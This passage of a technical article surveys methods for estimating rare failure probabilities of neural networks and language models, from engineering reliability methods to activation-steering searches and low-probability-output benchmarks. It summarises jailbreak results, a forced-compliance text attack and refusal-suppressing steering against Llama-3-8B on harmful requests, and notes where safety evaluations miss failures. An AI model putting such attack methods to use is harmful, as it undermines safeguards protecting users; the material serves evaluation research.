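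Curvature in the opposite direction lowers the probability. If the model fails only *inside* a sphere of radius 100, and the surface again passes 5 units from the mean, the failure region is convex. Φ(-5) is then a valid upper bound, but the true probability is below one in a trillion. The two failure regions have the same β and equally gentle curvature, yet their probabilities differ by a factor of billions.

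The second-order reliability method, SORM, corrects for curvature by fitting a parabolic surface at the design point. Breitung derived the standard formula in 1984:

p ≈ Φ(-β) × Π (1 + βκᵢ)^(-1/2)

The product runs over the d - 1 directions along the surface, and κᵢ is the curvature in each. The curvature is positive where the boundary bends away from the mean and negative where it bends around the mean. In the example with failures outside the sphere, every κᵢ is -1/100, so each direction multiplies the estimate by 1.026. All 511 directions together multiply it by about 490,000, which raises it to 14%. This is much closer than FORM's estimate but still about 16 times too high, because the formula becomes exact only as β grows with the number of dimensions fixed. The formula also requires the curvature in every direction, which takes a lot of computation for a large model, and it describes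 the surface only near the design point.

Engineers have known about these problems since at least 2004, when *A critical appraisal of reliability estimation procedures for high dimensions* warned that procedures that work well in low dimensions can become impractical in high ones. In *Geometric insight into the challenges of solving high-dimensional reliability problems* (2008), Katafygiotis and Zuev explained the difficulty using the geometry of high-dimensional space. According to the summary in *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* (2022), they described an "Important Ring", a thin shell around the mean that holds almost all the samples. The design point usually lies well inside this shell, and in strongly nonlinear problems the region around that point may contribute little to the failure probability.

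Even when FORM is exact, typical failures are far from the design point. If the boundary is flat and β = 5, a formula in Broccardo and Royset's paper gives failing activations an average distance of 5.19 units from the mean in the direction of the design point, so they are only just over the boundary. In the other 511 directions they vary as much as any other activation, which puts a typical one about 22.6 units from the design point. An evaluator who examined the model's behaviour at the design point would learn which direction leads to failure but would not see a typical failure.

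FORM can still work in high dimensions when the boundary is nearly flat. *Implications of high-dimensional geometry for structural reliability analysis* concludes that it may do well in many engineering problems of this kind, but that the method gives no measure of its own accuracy. Engineers assessing a bridge can often draw on experience with similar structures, but nobody has comparable experience with the failure regions of language models.

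### Measuring from typical activations

If almost no activations are near the mean, it makes more sense to measure the distance to failure from activations that do occur. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, do this for image classifiers, using a theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Let m be the median distance from a random Gaussian point to the nearest failure. Among all failure regions with the same probability p, a region with a flat boundary has the largest m, which is -Φ⁻¹(p). So m can't be more than that for any region, and rearranging gives

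p ≤ Φ(-m)

This holds for a failure region of any shape. In the example with failures outside the sphere, half of all activations are within about 2.35 units of the surface, so the failure probability is at most Φ(-2.35), or 0.94%, which is close to the true value of 0.87%. The estimate based on distance from the mean was 30,000 times too low. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) proves a related result for data on the surface of a high-dimensional sphere, linking any model's error rate to the average distance to the nearest error.

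The theorem also has a more general form, which lets an evaluator combine searches with sampling. If a share q of activations have a failure within distance m, then

p ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) - m)

Suppose an evaluator draws 3,000 independent activations and shows that none has a failure within 1.66 standard deviations. By the zero-failure bound, the probability q that an activation has a failure that close is at most one in a thousand, with 95% confidence. Since Φ⁻¹(0.001) is -3.09, the failure probability p is at most Φ(-4.75), or one in a million. An evaluator who checked only whether each activation itself fails would need three million trials without a failure to support the same limit.

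This gives an upper limit with a stated confidence from searches around a modest number of samples. The limit holds only if the activations are Gaussian far into the tail and each of the 3,000 searches is certain to find any failure within range. The searches that evaluators use on language models can miss such failures.

### When the search misses the nearest failure

A search that finds a failure at distance 6 shows that the nearest failure is *at most* 6 units away. An upper limit on p requires a guarantee that the nearest failure is *at least* some distance away. An incomplete search can only overstate β, which makes Φ(-β) smaller than its value at the true design point. If the search stops at 6 when the true β is 5, it yields Φ(-6), which is about 290 times smaller than Φ(-5).

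Breitung's *Is it time to adjust the sails?* gives a two-dimensional example with two failure regions on opposite sides of the mean. By Breitung's equations, their nearest points are at distances 6 and 5 from the mean. A score of zero means failure. Towards the further region, the score starts at only 0.6 but falls slowly. Towards the nearer one, it starts at 5 and falls ten times as fast. Breitung ran subset simulation, an engineering form of multilevel splitting that moves a population of samples towards failure in stages. The samples moved towards the further region because the score started lower in that direction, and they never found the nearer one. A gradient search that began at the mean would also go towards the further region.

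The usual remedy is to restart the search from different points. Breitung also recommends this, but only in the hope that enough restarts will find the nearest failure. *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition* (2023) also presents restarts as a way to improve the odds, and warns that searches that follow the slope downhill may still miss the global minimum. With hundreds of dimensions, it is hard to know how many restarts would be enough.

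Finding the nearest failure isn't always sufficient either. If the activations are Gaussian and the failure region consists of k convex parts at distances β₁ to βₖ, then

p ≤ Φ(-β₁) + ... + Φ(-βₖ)

A thousand parts, each at distance 5, could have a total probability of 2.9 in ten thousand. An evaluator who found one of them and applied FORM would report a figure up to a thousand times too low. Adding the parts' probabilities gives a valid upper limit only if the list of parts is complete.

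For some networks, a complete list of design points is possible in principle. In *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, Bai, Huang and colleagues locate these points with mixed-integer programming, a form of optimisation that can prove that no better solution exists. This suits networks built from linear pieces. Transformers contain other operations, and exact methods scale badly even on the simpler networks.

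Another option is to calculate a guaranteed minimum distance to failure. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) discusses some attempts. One well-known method only estimates the minimum, and its estimates often exceeded the distance to failures that attacks had already found. Another method gives guarantees, but when Webb and colleagues ran it on a small handwritten-digit classifier, it ran out of memory for all but the smallest perturbations.

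### Tests on image classifiers

Image classifiers are well suited to testing the flat-boundary assumption because an evaluator can add Gaussian noise to an image and so knows the input distribution exactly. Ford and colleagues ran this test on the photograph datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each image, they found the noise level at which the classifier got 1% of noisy copies wrong. They then used a gradient search to look for the nearest error and compared its distance with the 2.33 standard deviations that a flat boundary would imply. The two distances were close for most images.

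The biggest exception was a classifier trained to resist adversarial perturbations. Its nearest errors were further away than its error rate in noise implied, so FORM would have underestimated that rate. FORM may have the same problem with language models trained against activation perturbations, because such training could push the nearest failures further away without making failures correspondingly rare.

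A small error in distance can produce a large error in probability. For one photograph of a panda, the classifier labelled 0.1% of noisy copies as a miniature poodle. A flat boundary would put the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one 23% closer, at 0.189. With the noise level used, FORM would convert that distance into an error rate of 0.9%, nine times too high. A different attack on the same photograph found another wrong label at a distance of 0.024, which FORM would convert into 38%. Both estimates err on the side of caution because they overstate the probability of failure. The same percentage error in distance matters more when failures are rarer. At β = 5, a 23% error changes the probability by a factor of about 200.

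Webb and colleagues argue that the distance to the nearest failure is a poor measure of how common failures are, and they estimate the probability directly with multilevel splitting. They first tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Exact methods had already determined which of 500 safety properties could fail for this network. Splitting found a failure for all 172 properties that could fail and none for the other 328. Ordinary sampling missed eight of the 172, even with ten billion samples per property. On larger image classifiers, the splitting estimates agreed with ordinary sampling wherever failures were common enough to check.

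They also tracked a digit classifier as it was trained to resist perturbations of up to 0.1 per pixel. Failures under perturbations of up to 0.2 became rarer, but those under perturbations of up to 0.3 started to become more common after about 20 rounds. A measure based only on the nearest failure would not show that failures were increasing in the wider neighbourhood while training removed those close to each image.

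Later work uses the search to guide sampling. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023), in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, point out that an attack can't show whether the failure it finds is isolated or part of a large set. They use the model's gradients to steer a population of samples towards failure. They tested the method on an artificial problem with a flat boundary, where Φ(-β) is the exact failure probability. For a probability of one in a trillion, methods that used gradients were clearly more accurate than those that didn't, given the same amount of computation. In an earlier paper, *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021) treat the problem as a hypothesis test. They accept a network as robust around an input if its estimated failure probability is below a chosen level, and they prove guarantees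 that hold for a finite number of samples. This is close to the kind of statement a regulator would want, although it applies to noise that the evaluator chose.

*Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling* (Tit and Furon, 2024) makes the most direct use of the design-point idea. An adversarial attack finds where failures are likely, then importance sampling concentrates on that area and reweights the samples to estimate the failure probability under the original distribution. The samples can capture the shape of the failure boundary, so the attack's result doesn't have to represent the whole failure region. Tit and Furon compared the method with FORM and SORM and report accurate estimates for a variety of models on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They acknowledge that it depends on the quality of the attack and can't handle data with as many dimensions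 as ImageNet.

An MNIST image has 784 numbers, a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, and an ImageNet image at the usual resolution has about 150,000. One activation with 4,096 numbers is not far beyond the range where the method worked, but a perturbation spread over a short prompt of 37 tokens would have about as many dimensions as an ImageNet image.

In their work on evaluating autonomous vehicles, Arief, Cen and colleagues warn that the rarity of failures can lead evaluators to underestimate the risk in ways that are hard to detect. An existing method with a correctness guarantee can compute an upper bound on the risk, but only under certain conditions, which they say limits its practical use. Their own method, Deep Importance Sampling, uses a neural network to make the sampling more efficient, but it produces an estimate, which can't be used as an upper bound.

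## Could real inputs produce the perturbed activations?

The formulas that turn distance into probability treat activation space as continuous, with some chance of landing near every point. Real inputs are discrete text, and the activation at each token position depends only on that token and the ones before it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the first position can therefore have only 50,000 different activations at a given layer, and the tenth can have about 10^47. A search over perturbations can stop at any of the points in between, which no ten-token prompt produces.

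A pre-image of an activation is an input that produces it. A function is surjective if every possible output has a pre-image, and *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that a network is surjective if each of its blocks is. This applies to continuous inputs, but text supplies only a discrete set of input vectors, so even a surjective network can have activations that no text produces. For example, many models put the same marker at the start of every input. The marker's activation never changes, so no text produces a perturbed version of it.

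### Can a prompt reproduce a steered activation?

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) showed that two different prompts give different activations with probability one over the model's random initialization. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) extends this result to steering. It treats the squared distance between a steered activation from one prompt and an ordinary activation from another as a function of the model's parameters. This function is analytic (it equals its Taylor series near every point), so either it is zero everywhere or the parameters that make it zero have probability zero. The paper rules out the first possibility by constructing examples where the distance is nonzero. Because there are only finitely many prompts, the probability that any of them matches the steered activation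 is also zero.

The result covers both random steering vectors and vectors derived from contrasting sets of prompts. An evaluator could instead choose a vector that moves one activation exactly onto another prompt's, but the activations at the next token position would almost surely differ.

Mishra and colleagues also tried to recover prompts from activations in three models with about a billion parameters or fewer. Their algorithm tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, then moves to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations but failed at the first token on all the steered ones. Taking the nearest token at each position instead usually returned the original prompt, which the model answered in its normal way.

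The theorem concerns only exact matches, which limits its relevance to the failure probability. Adding a millionth of a unit to an ordinary activation would also, almost surely, give a vector that no prompt produces, yet the model's answer would rarely change. The failure probability depends on whether real inputs produce activations anywhere in the failure region, and Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work.

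The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic. An activation with 4,096 entries, stored as 16-bit numbers, has at most 2^65,536 possible values. There are more possible 4,200-token prompts than that, so some must share an activation at the last position. Mishra and colleagues got similar experimental results on a model with 4-bit numbers, but their proof doesn't cover rounding.

Akar's thesis, *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), tests near matches directly. Akar added a steering vector at the positions between the user's prompt and the model's answer, recorded the resulting activations at four layers, and searched for a 20-token suffix that would bring the unsteered model's activations as close to these as possible. For a vector that makes models answer in German, the suffixes did not match the activations exactly but still produced German answers to between 87% and 100%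 of 30 English prompts, depending on the model. In the one model where Akar tried adding the vector itself at the same positions, it produced German answers to 90% of prompts.

Results were weaker for a vector that suppresses refusals, and some suffixes matched the activations closely without producing the behaviour. Akar also replaced the tokens with freely chosen vectors, which came closer to the target activations than any text did. Rounding those vectors to the nearest real tokens produced no German answers.

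German is an easy case, because anyone can get a model to answer in German by asking. The RSA-2048 trigger is at the other extreme, because some input would produce the activation that records the factors, but nobody can find that input. An evaluator who can't find a prompt that produces a hit therefore hasn't shown that none exists.

### Why the length of a perturbation means little

If exact matches are too strict a test, an evaluator might ask whether a perturbation is small enough to be realistic. A perturbation's length is a poor guide to this when activations vary more in some directions than in others. In real models the differences can be extreme, because a few activation entries are far larger than the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports such entries in many models. In LLaMA2-7B they occur in two fixed dimensions, at the first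 token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest averages 2,557 across inputs, with a standard deviation of 141. An entry of median size averages 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.3. A change of 141 is therefore one standard deviation for the largest entry and 470 for the median one.

The model also depends heavily on these entries. When Sun and colleagues set four of them to zero, LLaMA2-7B's average accuracy on five standard tasks fell from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their average values instead made almost no difference. Zeroing the largest entry moves it by 18 standard deviations, so a search that did this would make the model fail in a way that ordinary inputs are very unlikely to cause.

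Massive activations are still common. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces them to a single channel in the input to one of the model's feed-forward blocks. When the value in that channel is extreme enough, the block outputs a massive activation. A perturbation along this channel might therefore have a much larger effect than its length suggests.

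Evaluators often measure a perturbation as a share of the activation's length, which makes the problem worse at tokens with massive entries. An activation that contains the value 2,557 has a length of at least 2,557, so a 10% budget allows a change of more than 255, enough to move a median-sized entry by about 850 standard deviations.

Two other scales are the perturbation's whitened length and its rank among natural distances (the distances between different prompts' activations). An invented example shows how the three scales can give conflicting results. Suppose a layer has 512 dimensions and its mean activation is 100 units long. Activations vary independently in each direction, following a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10 in each of 12 "wide" directions and 1 in each of the other 500 "narrow" ones. A typical activation is then about 108 units long, and two prompts' activations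 are typically about 58 units apart. The table describes a perturbation 20 units long.

| Scale | Along a wide direction | Along a narrow direction |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the activation's length | 18% | 18% |
| Rank among natural distances | Shorter than nearly all | Shorter than nearly all |
| Whitened length | 2 | 20 |

Only the whitened length distinguishes the two directions, and it also needs careful interpretation. The difference between two ordinary prompts has a whitened length of about 32, which is more than the perturbation's 20. But that difference is spread over all 512 directions, at roughly 1.4 standard deviations in each, whereas the perturbation moves 20 standard deviations along a single direction.

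A more informative measure is how often two prompts differ by at least 20 units *along the perturbation's own direction*. In this example, about 16% of pairs do so along a wide direction and almost none along a narrow one. An evaluator can measure this share on real activations without assuming that they are Gaussian. This is useful because heavy tails can survive whitening, as Parulekar and Liu warn. However, the measurement depends on the sample of prompts and can miss the rarest inputs.

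Natural distances also depend on the layer. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) reports an average distance of 81.59 units at the sixth layer of GPT-2 small. *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024) reports a typical distance of about 50 near the start of the same model. The same budget is therefore more restrictive at the later layer. Comparisons also need to use similar token positions, because the first token's activation can have a massive entry that puts it thousands of units from all the others.

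### How outputs change as activations move

Several experiments have measured how far an activation can move before the model's output changes. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took the last-token activations of two prompts after the first layer and moved in a straight line from one to the other. For dissimilar prompts, the output stayed nearly constant, changed sharply somewhere in the middle, then stayed nearly constant again. They call the flat stretches stable regions. For similar prompts, the change was gradual, which suggests that both activations lay in the same region.

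On 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps were sharper in larger models and grew sharper during training. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma, so stable regions may not be universal.

The flat stretches occur specifically around real activations. When Heimersheim and Mendel rotated a real GPT-2 activation in a random direction, the output barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. Artificial activations, drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real ones, had no flat stretch. Matching the mean and covariance therefore doesn't make an artificial activation behave like a real one, which is a problem for any method that samples from a fitted activation prior.

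Early results also suggested that moving towards another real activation changes the output sooner than moving in a random direction. Lee and Heimersheim found that this comparison was flawed because moving towards another activation partly subtracts the original one, and that subtraction has a large effect by itself. They instead used the difference between two unrelated activations as the direction. On average, these natural directions had almost the same effect as random directions with matching covariance, and both had more effect than random directions that ignored the covariance.

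Models seem to respond more strongly to changes along directions that represent particular concepts. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) computed directions for concepts such as gender and wealth in six models. In an example from Gemma-2-9B, rotating activations towards a concept changed later layers more than rotating them equally far in a random direction. By one measure, the output was about 70 times as sensitive to the most responsive directions they tried as to the least responsive.

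They also mixed pairs of concept directions. Their fitted formula, with a typical exponent of 2.3, implies that an even mixture must be about 5% larger than either direction alone to have the same effect, once the two are scaled so that the model is equally sensitive to each. The difference is small, but it means that rescaling the axes can't fully capture what the model responds to. Random directions showed essentially no such difference.

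A hit with no exact pre-image may lie in the same stable region as activations that real prompts produce, and the model would then probably fail on those prompts too. But stable regions can also make failures harder to find, because a search that starts from an ordinary activation begins on a flat stretch, where the gradient may give it little guidance. *Activation plateaus*, a study of GPT-2 Large, found that the sensitivity of the model's MLP blocks (its feed-forward parts) stays low on the flat stretches and rises sharply at the boundaries between them. The output also becomes flatter, with sharper jumps, as the number of layers between the change and the measurement increases. A search at an early layer can therefore make little progress for most of its budget and still be close to a failure.

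### Errors in both directions

A search overstates the risk when it counts failures that no real input can cause. Mishra and colleagues gave 572 harmful requests to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and to a version of it that other researchers had trained against activation perturbations. They used a steering attack and a simple text attack that forces the answer to begin with a particular compliant word. They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no standard refusal phrase.

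| Model | No attack | Text attack | Steering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Version trained against perturbations | 0% | 0% | 91.0% |

The two models look almost equally unsafe under steering, but they respond completely differently to the text attack. The text attack's 0% success rate on the second model shows that a high success rate under steering is weak evidence of failures under text, though another text attack might still work on that model.

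Holding a perturbation in place throughout an answer makes this kind of overstatement more likely. Steering usually adds the same vector at every token position, and Gu and colleagues add noise at each step of generation. A fixed vector keeps pushing in the same direction, even after the model has begun to refuse. A word in a prompt influences later tokens only through the model's own computation, and its effect can fade or change as the answer grows. Akar's method of adding the vector only before the answer begins is closer to what a prompt can do, and for German that was usually enough.

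A search understates the risk when its size limit, layer or token positions exclude activations that real inputs produce. At the sixth layer of GPT-2, a search within 20 units of one prompt's activations excludes most other prompts' activations, which are about 82 units away on average. Starting from many prompts helps only if the rare failing input produces activations close to those of a sampled prompt. The failing input may also differ from the sampled prompts at many token positions, as when a trigger is spread through a long document. A search that perturbs activations only at the last token has to reproduce the document's entire effect with one vector.

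Real text can also cause the same failure as steering while producing different activations. Mishra and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct up to 64 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers, followed by a new harmful request. With 32 or 64 examples, the model often complied, as it did under steering, but its activations were further from the steered ones than they were with no examples. A search confined to activations near the steered ones could miss this failure.

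A search that reports unreachable failures errs on the safe side only if the searched set contains every reachable failure. In that case, showing that the set contains no failures rules out all the real ones, and the unreachable states can only add false alarms. If the set leaves out some reachable failures, the search can miss them however many false alarms it raises. Suppose a search covers a thousand unreachable failing states but omits one reachable failing state, which arises in one query in 10,000. Developers could train away all thousand and find no failures in the next search, while the model kept failing on one query in 10,000.

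A search may also find an unreachable hit before a reachable one. If the evaluator dismisses the first hit as unrealistic and stops, the search provides no evidence about failures that real inputs could cause.

An evaluator could enlarge the budget until the set was sure to contain every activation that real inputs produce. In GPT-2, this would mean allowing perturbations well over 80 units long in every direction. A budget that large would let the search make almost any model fail, as a Surgeon with no limits can. The test then couldn't support an upper limit on those models' failure probabilities.

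## Can failure probability be estimated from activation statistics?

A perturbation budget treats all the activations within it alike, whether they arise in one query in ten or never. An evaluator could replace the budget with a probability distribution over activations. The failure probability p would then be the share of that distribution inside the failure region. But the evaluator has only a sample of activations, and rare failures lie outside it, so the evaluator has to extrapolate the distribution to regions without data. Researchers have tried several ways of doing this on models small enough to check the results by brute-force sampling.

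### A benchmark with known answers

Wu and Hilton built a benchmark from three transformers with one, two and four layers. Their stand-in for failure was the model ranking one chosen token, the target, above the other 48,261 in its vocabulary. They defined eight input distributions, including strings of hexadecimal characters, English words in random order, and scraps of Python code that end in a colon. The tokens in a prompt are independent random draws, so most prompts are gibberish, but each prompt's exact probability is easy to calculate.

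For each model and distribution, they ran 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random prompts and counted how often each token ranked first. They then chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. Each estimation method had a budget of about 2^16 (65,536) model calls. With that budget, plain sampling would never produce most of the targets, so it would estimate their probabilities as zero.

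They scored each estimate p̂ against the reference probability p with the Itakura-Saito loss:

p/p̂ - ln(p/p̂) - 1

The loss is 0 for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low, so it penalises underestimates more. An estimate of exactly zero has an infinite loss, and some methods often returned zero. Wu and Hilton therefore replaced each method's estimate x with ax^c + b, choosing the constants to minimise the loss on targets with known probabilities. The constant b raises the zeros to a small positive number. Their baseline, which represents plain sampling, was the best single guess for all the targets.

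### Searching over inputs

Two of the methods search for prompts that produce the target. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) uses gradients to measure how much each possible token, at each position, raises the target's score on average. It then makes the tokens that raise the score more likely, draws new prompts, and repeats the process for 256 batches. Because it treats each position separately, it can miss a target that the model produces only when, for example, the last two tokens are the same.

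Metropolis-Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) can find such combinations. It takes a random walk through prompts, changing one token at a time and favouring prompts that give the target a high score. Both methods reweight the prompts they find to estimate the target's probability under the original prompt distribution. If a method finds no prompt that produces the target, its estimate is zero.

### Quadratic Logit Decomposition

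Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) doesn't need to find such a prompt. It works on the final activation, from which the model computes each token's score, or logit. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on n random prompts, record the final activations, and whiten them.
2. Find the shortest whitened vector for which the target wins, which is the design point. Call its direction d.
3. Split each whitened activation into a, its component along d, and b, everything else.
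4. Combine every a with every b, which makes n² synthetic activations, and report the share for which the target wins.

With 65,536 samples, QLD gets 4.3 billion synthetic activations by pairing every a with every b, as many as there are prompts in the reference sample. For a given b, the values of a that give the target the highest logit form a single interval, so the program sorts the a values and counts how many fall inside instead of checking every pair.

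Recombining lets QLD estimate the probability of an event that is unlikely to appear in the samples, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the target wins only when a is large and b is favourable, and each happens on one prompt in 1,000. Among 10,000 samples, about 10 have a large a and about 10 have a favourable b. If a and b are independent, there is about a 1% chance that at least one sample has both. Of the 100 million synthetic activations, about 10 × 10 = 100 have both, so QLD estimates the probability as one in a million.

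This estimate is correct if a and b are independent. But if b were favourable on a tenth of the prompts that make a large, the true probability would be one in 10,000, a hundred times the estimate. If the two never coincided, it would be zero. QLD would give about the same answer in all three cases, because it discards the information about which values of a and b occurred together. Whitening ensures only that a and b are uncorrelated, and uncorrelated quantities can still reach their extremes together more often than independent ones.

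QLD saves the most samples when a and b affect the outcome equally. It then needs about p^(-1/2) samples, so estimating a probability of one in 100 million takes about 10,000 samples, compared with about 100 million for plain sampling. If the outcome depends on a alone, recombining adds nothing. Because b has 511 dimensions, a has to lie along an unusually influential direction to matter as much, which is why Wu and Hilton split along the design point's direction.

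The table gives average losses on the four-layer model. The last column converts each loss into the factor by which a method would have to overestimate every target to produce that loss. Gaussian Logit Difference is a simple method that fits a Gaussian to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

| Method | Average loss | Equivalent overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.62 | 36 times |
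| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.48 | 32 times |
| QLD | 2.16 | 23 times |
| ITGIS | 1.92 | 18 times |
| MHIS | 1.48 | 11 times |

So QLD extracts some information from the activations, but even the best method is far from precise. Losses also vary widely between input distributions, which the averages don't show. On prompts that set up a simple pattern for the model to continue, MHIS had a loss of 0.55, while QLD's loss of 2.39 was barely better than that of a constant guess. On random Spanish tokens, QLD did better than MHIS, with a loss of 1.77 against 2.19.

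When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, its results improved at first and then levelled off, still worse than those of the input searches. They attribute the remaining error to the independence assumption, because sampling noise would have kept shrinking as the sample grew.

### Multilevel splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu replace the recombination step with multilevel splitting. Their method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), scores each activation by the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token. The target becomes the top token when the score reaches zero. Few activations reach zero directly, so the method raises the required score in stages and multiplies the fractions that pass each stage to estimate the probability.

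Suppose that an evaluator starts with 1,000 activations and that nearly all of them score below -10. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Stage | Required score | Share that reaches it | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -12 | 10% | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | -8 | 10% | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | -5 | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | -2 | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5 | 0 | 20% | 1 in 50,000 |

After each stage, the program discards the activations that fell short and copies the survivors until there are 1,000 again. Identical copies would add no information, so the program moves each one around at random, rejecting any move that takes it below the score it has already reached. Multiplying the fractions that survived each stage gives an estimate for p of one in 50,000. A plain random sample of 1,000 would have a 2% chance of containing an activation this rare.

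GA-AMLS uses 2,000 activations and keeps about the top 40% at each stage, so it takes about 23 stages to reach a probability of one in a billion. Small errors can build up over that many stages. If the survival share came out 10% too high in relative terms at every stage, the final estimate would be about nine times the true value.

The random moves use the activation prior to determine which activations are plausible. Parulekar and Liu whiten 65,536 sampled activations and model each whitened coordinate as an independent draw from a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, a bell curve with heavier tails than a Gaussian. Its draws exceed 5 about once in 490, compared with about once in 3.5 million for a standard Gaussian. Each move drifts towards activations that are more likely under the prior, with some random noise added.

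The method therefore still assumes independence, as Parulekar and Liu acknowledge, but the evaluator can see this assumption and replace it. The estimate is the probability that an activation drawn from the prior makes the model produce the target output, so it is only as accurate as the prior.

### How much the answer depends on the prior

The choice of prior has a large effect on the loss. In tuning runs that differed only in the prior, a Gaussian prior gave a higher loss than a Student-t prior, by a median factor of 5.12. The target probabilities in these runs were between 10^-5 and 10^-3, large enough to check by plain sampling.

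The effect can be much larger for rarer targets. Parulekar and Liu took 12 targets from the hexadecimal prompts in the two-layer model and counted how many estimates were at least a thousand times too low. The heaviest-tailed prior they tried, with three degrees of freedom, produced none. Their default of five degrees produced one, ten degrees produced six, and a Gaussian produced 11. On English words and Python code, the prior made little difference.

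These priors are all meant to describe the same activations, but they produce very different estimates in the tail. On the benchmark, the reference probabilities show which prior works best. An evaluator of a large model would have to choose one by checking it against more common failures, then assume it stays accurate for rare ones. The benchmark results give little reason to expect that accuracy to carry over, since the best prior for one kind of prompt wasn't clearly needed for another.

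Repeating the calculation doesn't reveal this kind of error. When Parulekar and Liu ran GA-AMLS five times on the same target, the results had a typical spread of at most about 25%. But the error varied from target to target by a factor of 5 to more than 1,000, depending on the model and prompts. A confidence interval computed from repeated runs would therefore be narrow and would often exclude the true probability.

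Parulekar and Liu also checked whether the random moves were too short to explore the allowed region. Each stage allowed 900 steps, and the activations' scores became effectively unrelated to their earlier values within tens of steps. They conclude that a mismatch between the prior and the real activations more plausibly explains the worst underestimates. When they replaced the independent coordinates with ones whose extreme values tend to occur together, the one severe underestimate under the default prior disappeared.

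### Why the ranking of methods changes

Wu and Hilton's formula for adjusting estimates needs targets whose true probabilities are already known. For the rare failures of a deployed model, nobody has those. Parulekar and Liu therefore scored the raw estimates, using a loss that stays finite at zero:

∫ (t - p)(t + ε)^(-α) dt, from t = p to t = p̂

The small constant ε prevents an infinite loss, and α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. With α at 1.5, the loss penalizes an estimate ten times too low about as much as one ten times too high. With α at 2, it penalizes underestimates more and is nearly the same as Wu and Hilton's loss. The average is also weighted so that the more common targets don't dominate.

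The table shows four-layer results under each scoring rule. The scales differ, so only losses in the same column are comparable.

| Method | Wu and Hilton, after adjustment | Raw estimates, equal penalties | Raw estimates, underestimates cost more |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 1.48 | 380 | 279,000 |
| ITGIS | 1.92 | 707 | 538,000 |
| QLD | 2.16 | 47 | 857 |
| GA-AMLS | not tested | 28 | 4,547 |

The input searches go from best to worst because they often return zero for the rarest targets. Wu and Hilton's adjustment replaces those zeros with a sensible small number, but only because it uses the true probabilities of similar targets. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the QLD code, which helped QLD, but the other two methods' scores changed far too much for that fix to be the main reason for the new ranking.

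The ranking of QLD and GA-AMLS also depends on how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates. With equal penalties for underestimates and overestimates, GA-AMLS did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well as QLD on the two-layer model. With a heavier penalty on underestimates, QLD did better on all three, because it tends to estimate too high, especially for the rarest targets. GA-AMLS also takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD for each target.

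QLD usually overestimates, but it doesn't provide an upper limit because it badly underestimates on a few targets. Its average loss on hexadecimal prompts in the four-layer model was about 6,750 under the heavier penalty. Even an estimate a million times too high would produce a loss of only about 13, so an average that large must come from estimates that were far too low.

The reference probabilities are uncertain too. A target with a probability of 10^-9 should rank first about four times in 4.3 billion prompts, so the relative standard error of its reference is about 48%. At 10^-8 it is about 15%. This noise is small compared with the methods' errors, but it makes methods with similar errors hard to compare. Among targets with probabilities above roughly 5 in 10 million, where the references are reliable, QLD beat GA-AMLS on the two-layer and four-layer models even with equal penalties.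 The advantage of GA-AMLS is mostly on rarer targets.

Parulekar and Liu describe GA-AMLS as "not a formal safety-certification method" and recommend combining its estimates with tests on real inputs. All their results come from small models, random tokens and single-token outputs. They say nobody has tested whether a simple Student-t prior would be adequate for a modern model.

### Deducing probabilities from structure

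QLD and GA-AMLS both rely on sampled activations. If a failure depends on an internal feature that is inactive on every sampled prompt, neither method has any data on how that feature behaves. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to deduce the probability from the model's weights instead, so that the estimate can include behaviour that appears in no sample.

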